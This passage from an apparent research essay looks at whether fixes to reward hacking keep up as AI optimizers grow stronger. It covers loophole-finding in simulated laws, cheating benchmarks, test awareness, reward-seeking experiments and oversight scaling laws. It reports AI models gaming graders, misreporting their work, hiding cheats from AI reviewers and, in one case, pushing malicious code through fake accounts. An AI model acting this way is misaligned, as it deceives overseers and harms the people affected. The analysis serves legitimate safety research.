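Larger penalties delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many historical patches the model rediscovered. In the social-media environment, the penalty is 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. Liu and colleagues varied such penalties from zero to 20 times their normal size, and the model still rediscovered most of the patches at the highest setting.

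The likely reason is that the penalties fall on bad outcomes, so a plan that avoids those outcomes loses nothing however large the penalties become. The reward also depends on how plans rank, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes their order or prevents a record. Penalties worked much better in Countdown-Code because a program could detect the cheating itself.

The researchers tried several changes to the training on three environments: insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Reducing the randomness of the model's writing worked best, lowering the share of amendments it matched from 70% to 57%. If each environment has ten amendments, as the airline one does, the difference is four out of 30. Reducing randomness also made the plans less varied, so it would probably hinder the search for good ideas as well as bad ones. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original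 version made almost no difference.

When asked to judge its own discoveries, the model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was fairly reliable at flagging exploits that raised obvious legal or ethical problems, but it often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions among several institutions. Models frequently refused when the researchers asked outright for a way to game a rule, but almost never when the task was to maximize points.

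### A hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five historical environments.

| Environment | Exploits found | Patches added | Round of best score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |

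The 219 exploits support Yudkowsky's expectation that patches in a rich domain will keep missing something. Conditions for repair were unusually good, because the patch-writer saw every successful exploit and responded before the next round. Liu and colleagues report that exploits kept accumulating throughout the 100 rounds and conclude that the process does not settle.

The scores support the view that repair can keep pace. The highest score came by round 50 in all five environments, and by round 12 in three of them. The best airline plan came in the first round, before any patch or training. If harm roughly follows the score, later exploits tended to do less damage than early ones, and each new exploit lasted only one round, so repair kept pace here even though it never finished. However, the score measures what the exploiter gains, and an exploit that earns a company little can still harm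 its customers badly.

The drop in scores could have other causes. A hundred rounds of training on one task may have made the model a worse planner, and an equally long run without patches would help to test this. In the last round, none of the plans passed the validity check in four of the five environments, and about one in six passed in the fifth. Perhaps few exploits were left by then, but the dozens of patches might also have stopped exploitation by forbidding nearly everything, including honest plans. The experiment did not measure what an honest traveller could still do under 54 patches.

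A short list of exploits doesn't prove that a rule is sound. The model found the fewest exploits in the basketball environment, but it also missed 70% of the weaknesses that the real league had already had to fix.

### Patching the score and patching the mechanism

Many patches limited how an exploit earned points without changing why it worked. In one airline plan produced by the evolutionary search, a traveller saves $107 by buying separate tickets from New York to Charlotte and from Charlotte to Los Angeles instead of a direct flight. The plan also keeps the reported saving within a $90 cap, which an earlier patch had apparently introduced. The cap limited the reported saving, which produced the score, but didn't change the airline's pricing, under which two short flights cost less than one long one.

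The drug-patent environment shows the same problem over a longer series of reforms. It is based on the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which was meant to bring cheaper generic drugs to market sooner. A brand-name company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay the competitor's approval for 30 months, and companies used to obtain several delays in a row. The first patch in the simulation closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which a brand-name company pays a competitor to stay off the market, a practice that the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches limited the number of lawsuits per drug, the total protection a company could get by reformulating a drug, and "product hopping" (moving patients to a slightly different version before the generic arrives). Congress has considered such limits but not passed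 them.

Each of these patches closes one way for the company to obtain delay, but delay remains very profitable. In the 100-round run, later plans adapted to the wording of the patches but kept the structure of the exploit. Real companies have done much the same. The Act's procedures still allow successive, questionable lawsuits, often based on follow-on patents that add no real innovation, and Bonis, Kesselheim and Tu (2025), in *Serial patent litigation*, find that brand-name firms increasingly use such lawsuits to hold off generics. A patch could instead make delay itself less profitable, for instance by requiring a company that loses a weak case to give up what it earned in the meantime.

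The match with history is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues describe it as a tendency and give this one environment as their example. Only two of the reforms had taken effect, so a random order would have been right half the time. Both reforms were also public long before anyone trained Qwen or Gemini, so either model might have reproduced them from its training data.

### How far to trust the simulation

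Language models simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged the matches. No human regulator took part, so the patches may be shallow more because of Gemini 3 Flash than because of patching itself. A regulator who understood the airline's pricing might not have tried to cap reported savings.

The simulator is also a proxy that optimizers can exploit. The evolutionary search filled its airline plans with imaginary technology, such as "micro-entropy pulses" to hide bookings from the airline, because plans with impressive inventions scored well. The simulator also relies on a fixed list of actions, so a new exploit that matched nothing on the list would earn no points.

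The judge, again Gemini, credited broad plans generously. It matched one airline plan to nine of the ten real amendments. That plan recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper connecting flight and gets off at the layover. But it also included things any careful traveller might do, such as comparing fuel surcharges and booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead.

Liu and colleagues checked the judge against people with legal training, but versions of the paper report different results. In one, two readers agreed on 83 of 100 pairs of plan and amendment. The judge had found a match in 36 of those 83, and the readers rejected 12 of the 36. Another version reports much closer agreement, with only seven disagreements. In both, the judge sometimes counted as exploits plans that did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes under European privacy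 law. These errors inflate the 91% figure even if, as Liu and colleagues argue, they don't affect the 61%.

The models may have relied on memory in all the historical cases, because news reports and policy documents had described these loopholes and their repairs. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since the models also found many of the loopholes in invented worlds, though those loopholes followed well-known patterns. There is less evidence that the trained model discovered weaknesses nobody had noticed. Only 29 of its historical plans matched no amendment, and the researchers say most such plans were lawful behaviour that happened to score points.

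Stronger evidence of new discoveries comes from Germany. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of weaknesses in German law that, to their knowledge, were previously unrecorded. The researchers add that courts block most exploits through interpretation. SocioHack has no courts, so a plan that follows the wording of a rule succeeds even if a judge would reject it. That makes its rules easier to exploit than many real ones, although the disputes over diesel cars show that courts can take years and still disagree.

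Courts offer less protection against what Sadler and Sherburn call a "legal zero-day". *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes this as a newly discovered flaw in the law that does serious damage before any legal process can respond and takes a long time to correct. SocioHack's loopholes are historical, so they cannot show how readily a model would find a legal zero-day.

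### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Liu and colleagues propose running the same search on draft rules, so that legislators can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. They grouped 781 of the model's plans into 167 patterns, 23 of which appeared in more than one area of regulation. From these they suggest a checklist of features to look for, including sharp thresholds, loose definitions, limits that apply per company or per person, procedural delays and clauses that conflict. Thresholds deserve particular attention because evading them accounted for half of the labels an AI judge gave to the trained model's historical exploits.

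A ministry could start by asking a model for 60 plans, without training it. Simple sampling rediscovered 54% of the historical patches, so this would give officials much of the benefit at little cost. Training is more demanding because someone has to build a simulator that lists what people might do and what would follow. For a new law, officials would have to anticipate some of the behaviour they want the test to reveal. They would also need experts to check the results, as Liu and colleagues stress. Finding no loopholes would not mean that the draft was safe, since the trained model missed 39% of the documented ones.

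The loop may be at least as useful for testing a proposed patch. Officials could add the patch, run the search again and check whether the new plans rely on the same mechanism as the old ones. They could learn in days, rather than after years of court cases, whether a limit on repeated delays merely moves a drug company from one kind of lawsuit to another. Xiaomi repeatedly attacked its own coding environments in a similar way and eventually found nothing. But its engineers could delete the leaked answers that made copying possible, whereas legislators can rarely remove a company's reason to want a delay.

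Legislators may also leave a known weakness in place. In an earlier article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier suggested testing new tax laws for loopholes and noted that the results would become part of the debate but might not lead to repairs. He worried more about existing laws, where an AI system might find hundreds of loopholes at once. Testing drafts does not protect those older laws, and anyone who wants to exploit them can run the same search.

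## Falling cheating rates in released AI models, and what they show

If developers' repairs during training work, the models they release should cheat less than earlier ones did. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported frequent reward hacking by the leading models of the time. That year, Palisade Research also told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, while the older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36%. On that evidence, cheating was becoming more common as models improved.

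### Rates by model

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

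| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and a single cheat in five repeats of one scenario would produce a score of 0.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

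According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. The rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

These figures are the best evidence so far that repair is working in AI. If capability alone drove cheating, the strongest models should cheat most, but several of them have among the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table. Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5. The large gap between developers also suggests that the rate depends on how hard a company works to close exploits. If so, the companies with high rates could copy what the others do.

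However, Gray Swan doesn't measure effort. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat, and it may also be better at recognizing a test. Either could produce a similar ranking. In the chess game, o3 had no honest way to win, so its 88% can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on ordinary tasks.

### Tests that show less progress

Some misbehaviour has become more common from one model generation to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, simulated cybersecurity tests in which a model could attack targets outside its task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the filters that normally block these attacks to see what the model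 would attempt. The model in Gray Swan's table is a later version, so OpenAI may have repaired the problem since, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

Cheating was also common in other cybersecurity tests last summer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July test by AISI cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment that tested 22 models on 23 tasks, using three versions of the prompt. Auditors examined each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

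The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which resembles a nearest unblocked strategy.

An agent that rarely cheats alone may also cheat more often in a group, which a benchmark that runs each agent separately would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,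 compared with 2% of the others.

### When a model recognizes the test

In November 2026 peralice, a pseudonymous researcher at Goodhart Labs, tested whether models cheat less when they know that someone is measuring their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

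peralice calls the result very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and the cost of the runs limited it to one added line, which was much more obvious than anything a model would normally see. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but after a comment by a reader, Tim Hua, peralice was no longer sure of this and changed it.

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. This could be real progress, but a model may also suspect a test when nobody mentions one. Suppose Fable 5.2 cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 57% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 46% of the ordinary runs, its average cheating rate would be 34%, even with no improvement in how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The experiment didn't measure suspicion, so it can't show how much of the fall is real.

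The drop to 7% may also have a more innocent explanation. A model that was trying to be helpful could cheat less because the line gives it information about what the user wants. A shortcut might seem acceptable to someone who only needs a result, but it would obviously spoil a measurement of behaviour.

The same post also reports worse results for Fable 5.2. On a wider benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the grader had flagged some innocent runs, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded fine. peralice then found that its code used different numbers from the ones it claimed, and that the difference mattered. An evaluator who relied on the model's own account of its work would have undercounted its cheating. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scorer on a coding task that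 wasn't a honeypot, and peralice had the impression that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is relevant to peralice's experiment because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

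A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often test awareness affects a decision, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the results. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know whether the 3.1% rate in the sandbox would hold in real use.

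Test awareness can raise or lower the cheating rate. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, gave models conflicting goals and placed honeypots in real software projects. Models that recognized a test usually schemed less, with notable exceptions. Mythos 5 is an example of the opposite effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test. In the worst case, described in AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

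Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

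### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model might behave well in tests because it has learned to think about its grader. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the developers' wishes. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

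The researchers wrote two matching sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, so that each copy learned the claims much as a model learns facts from ordinary text. They did not put the claims in a prompt, because the model might have treated them as false or recognized a test. They then gave both copies coding tasks in which breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor would help them finish.

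The researchers used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, from an RL run for OpenAI's o3. At a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

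The gaps are more informative than the individual rates. At the earlier checkpoint, both copies broke promises much less often than the model had before it saw any documents, probably because all the documents mentioned honesty so often. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the grader and other authorities disagreed about matters such as quotation marks. During training, models tended to become more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while their sensitivity to the other authorities changed comparatively little.

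These checkpoints show a tendency that safety training would have to overcome, but not how the released o3 would behave, because they came from a run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Leaving exploits open during training may strengthen the tendency. In versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained in reward hacking, Højmark and colleagues found an average shift of 86 points towards the grader's preferences, up from 33 in the original.

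Reward-seeking would also make a repair harder to judge. If developers penalize a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that graders punish lying in that setting. Its measured behaviour would then improve, but it would have no reason to behave well where it expected no grader, or a careless one. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in a training task where Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. In such cases the model sometimes chose the answer it expected to be rewarded.

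### Whether penalties teach honesty or concealment

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher now at METR, gave a general argument for this worry in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Developers can penalize only the misbehaviour they observe. A model can avoid the penalty by behaving well, or by misbehaving only when it expects nobody to notice, and training rewards both. Wentworth's worry about hidden faults applies even to a simple system, while Cotra's applies to a model that understands its overseers well enough to predict what they will catch.

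The observed cheating rate could fall much further than the true rate. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a cheat earns 1 point if undetected and nothing if caught. On half the tasks the checks catch 90% of cheats, and on the other half they catch 10%. A model that always cheats averages 0.5 points, the same as a model that never does. But a model that is honest on the well-checked tasks and cheats on the others averages 0.7, so training favours this strategy over both. If a model that always cheats switches to it, the share of runs in which developers catch a cheat falls from 50% to 5%, while the true cheating rate falls only from 100% to 50%.

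The reply to Cotra is that penalties can also teach honesty. In the same example, if the checks caught 80% of cheats on every task, cheating would earn an average of 0.2 points and honesty 0.5, so honesty would be the best policy on every task. If the model can't tell which tasks have good checks, it can't cheat selectively, and even a small improvement in the weaker checks would make honesty more rewarding than cheating. Growing test awareness is a concern partly because it could help a model tell which tasks have good checks.

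Avoiding cheating altogether may also be easier for a model to learn than the details of where people check for it. In the Countdown-Code experiments, penalizing one form of cheating also reduced another, as one would expect if the model had learned something broader than to avoid the penalized form. That model was small, though, and may not have been capable enough to work out where the checks were weak.

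More capable agents behaved in a way that fits Cotra's side of the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said in *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. Having read that an AI would review their transcripts, they then spent five days trying to hide the cheat rather than giving it up. The incident doesn't show that penalties in training taught them to hide cheating. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which may have contributed, and Cotra also pointed to training that rewards persistence.

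### Evidence that could settle the question

Honesty and concealment lead to different behaviour when a model expects no check. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. peralice's experiment tested this on a small scale. A stronger version would use many environments and compare the line about measuring behaviour with an irrelevant line of similar length. A low cheating rate that barely changed would favour honesty, while a low rate that rose sharply when the model thought it was doing ordinary work would favour concealment.

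More realistic tests help for the same reason. Besides the honeypots in real software projects, Anthropic has built Siren, a set of realistic simulations that tempt agents to misbehave, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). Records from actual use would be better, but the public ones are poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and researchers can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. A developer could instead audit a random sample of real work as thoroughly as it checks benchmark results. If a model cheats in 1% of tests but 10% of the audited work, the benchmark understates how often it cheats in real use.

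Exploits that no one has penalized or warned about also help test whether a model has learned a general lesson not to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds exploits into coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect their use, and tests whether a warning in the prompt also prevents cheats it doesn't mention. Automatic detection avoids the problem peralice ran into, where a model's plausible account of its work made a cheat look like a grader's mistake.

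Developers could also repeat the contrasting-beliefs experiment before and after safety training. If safety training changes what a model is trying to do, the 78-point gap should shrink towards zero. If it only teaches the model that graders reward honesty, changing that belief should make the model break promises again. The test has to be subtle, because models can recognize simpler versions. When Højmark and colleagues openly presented a conflict between users and a grader, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

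## Whether those who design metrics improve as fast as those who optimize them

Lenat's opponent in the 1981 wargame final hadn't found his exploit but could check it with a few calculations. The organizers understood it too, yet their new rules didn't stop Lenat. Finding an exploit, recognizing one and writing a proxy that resists a class of them are different skills, and a metric designer doesn't have to match the optimizer at all three.

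A designer can be much worse than the optimizer at finding exploits and still keep up, as long as someone else finds them before they do much harm. The FIA has far fewer engineers than the racing teams it regulates, but rival teams do much of the searching for it. An AI developer can train a separate model to search for exploits, as Xiaomi did, or wait for the model in training to find one and then read that model's logs.

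Recognizing an exploit usually takes less skill than finding it, just as checking a sudoku takes less skill than solving one. Someone who sees the robot hand from the side can understand the trick without knowing robotics. But this advantage exists only when the explanation is short enough to follow and someone can observe the harm. If an exploit depends on how tens of thousands of lines of code interact, a reviewer may be unable to confirm it even after a warning.

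Writing a resistant proxy is the hardest of these tasks, because the designer has to cover exploits that nobody has found yet, while the optimizer needs only one that the designer missed. A designer who understands why an exploit is rewarded can make up for some of the difference in skill. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Proof-of-Use*, 2025) studied research agents that learned to call search tools without using the results, because the reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the calls. They made the agent cite its evidence at each step, rather than banning particular kinds of empty search. They also rewarded it for changing its verdict on the evidence when they tampered with what it had cited.

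### How much optimization a proxy can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far an optimizer can push a proxy before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its judgments. Then they optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure true quality.

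In best-of-n selection, the simplest method Gao and colleagues tried, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. They define the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. True quality followed the curve d(a − bd), where a is the initial gain per unit of distance and b is the rate at which exploitation reduces that gain as d grows.

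If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By d = 10 it is back to zero, the level of the starting model. If the designer improves the proxy and halves b, quality peaks at 5 when d is 10. The optimizer can now go twice as far before quality starts to fall, but if it continues to d = 20, quality is back to zero again.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, quality followed d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

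Some of the 2022 results favour designers. Larger reward models had a lower b, and more training data also reduced exploitation. The size of the optimizer hardly mattered. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true quality at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy score and true score was about the same for both.

That comparison covered only two model sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The benefit of a larger reward model also grew only with the logarithm of its size, so each equal improvement required multiplying its parameter count again.

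Larger graders are also not always better. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that gamed the grader. The models' average rates of choosing the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%, and the largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of attack. On one kind of attack, one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

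### Retraining the reward model

A designer can also keep retraining a modest reward model on the optimizer's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts how much this helps. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, total quality is d(a − b log(d/k)), which is bd log k more than a single round would give. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount of quality.

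These diminishing returns apply to a fixed total distance. If the distance and the number of rounds both double, d/k stays the same and quality doubles too. According to the formula, repair keeps pace as long as the number of rounds grows as fast as the amount of optimization. This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail at some point as rounds get shorter.

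Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a large reward model in place of human judges. Heavy optimization drove the true score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive under the same amount of optimization. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained with every method.

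Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round helped, which suggests that patches can accumulate. Restarting each round from the original language model also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a model that had already learned to exploit its grader, that model often failed to recover, even with a better grader. An AI developer can restart in this way, but an education ministry can't make teachers forget how to coach for a test. The language model was small and started each round with the same capability, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining the grader would keep up with an optimizer that improves between rounds.

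### When gaming begins suddenly

If true quality rises and then falls smoothly as optimization increases, a designer who measures it often enough can stop near the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that gaming can also begin abruptly as agents become more capable. They trained agents of many sizes on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. True reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

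In the highway simulation, for example, only the larger networks blocked the on-ramp to keep average speed high. The smaller networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. A designer who had tested only small networks would have thought average speed was a good proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Checking whether the proxy was correlated with the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were correlated in most of their simulations.

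Later work has found similar thresholds in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 on a measure of how well it had learned to reason about its grader, and it rarely hacked. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.82. A threshold can also appear within one training run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that could rewrite their own tests. Their attempts to do so failed for about ten steps, and they then shifted to honest solutions. After about step 25 they began rewriting tests again and succeeded, so someone who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

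Results from stronger coding agents complicate this picture. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests than weaker models' did, though even the strongest scored lower.

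Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a reward hacking gap, but ordinary mistakes also contribute to it. A weak model may write features that don't work together. Other cases were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the inputs of the visible tests. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size.

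The effect of task size matters because people tend to give better models harder work. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. It did not rule out that hacking had only moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more as tasks became harder. A model might therefore hack less than its predecessor on every task they share and still hack just as often in use.

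The amount of reinforcement learning may matter as much as general ability. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark, while a related model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the survey that reports these figures, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models.

Designers have also become better at predicting when gaming will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast when a model with 4 billion would start hacking in at least half of its attempts. Their forecasts of the typical starting point were off by 11.3%. By using the simulator to help reorder the training tasks, they delayed that point by an average of 97%. Sudden changes can therefore sometimes be predicted,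 but the researchers knew the loopholes in advance and could detect their use, so the method wouldn't warn of an exploit that nobody had thought of.

### Designers who use AI themselves

Some of the designers with the best access to AI say their work is getting harder. According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL "becomes harder as models advance" and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove faulty training environments.

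AI probably helps most with finding exploits, since a developer can set a model as capable as the optimizer to search for them. It is less reliable at recognizing them. SocioHack's trained model, for instance, failed to flag most of its own exploits. Having people make the final judgment doesn't solve this, because training on human approval can make a model more persuasive. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often after such training.

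A developer may also prefer to supervise a new model with an older one that it already trusts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes research finding that weak models can judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the capability gap is too large. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to evade it, and studied how each side's skill changed with the models' general ability.

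In three of the games, greater ability helped overseers more than evaders. In Debate, for instance, where a judge decides which of two arguing models is right, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The exception was Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects the code. Evaders gained more in that game, mainly because they wrote working backdoors more often rather than hiding them better. Overseers might therefore keep up in many tasks if both sides improved together, but an older model that supervises a newer one is usually less capable to begin with.

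### Amplifying the overseer

Christiano hopes that overseers can become more capable along with the systems they oversee. In iterated amplification, which he and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person divides a hard question among several copies of a current AI system and combines their answers. The developers train the next system to match what the person and the copies can do together, and the person then works with copies of that system. At each stage, the overseer is a person with AI help, so the overseer's ability can rise as the models improve.

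Engels and colleagues quantify a related idea, nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. They measure ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. In an evenly balanced game, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven.

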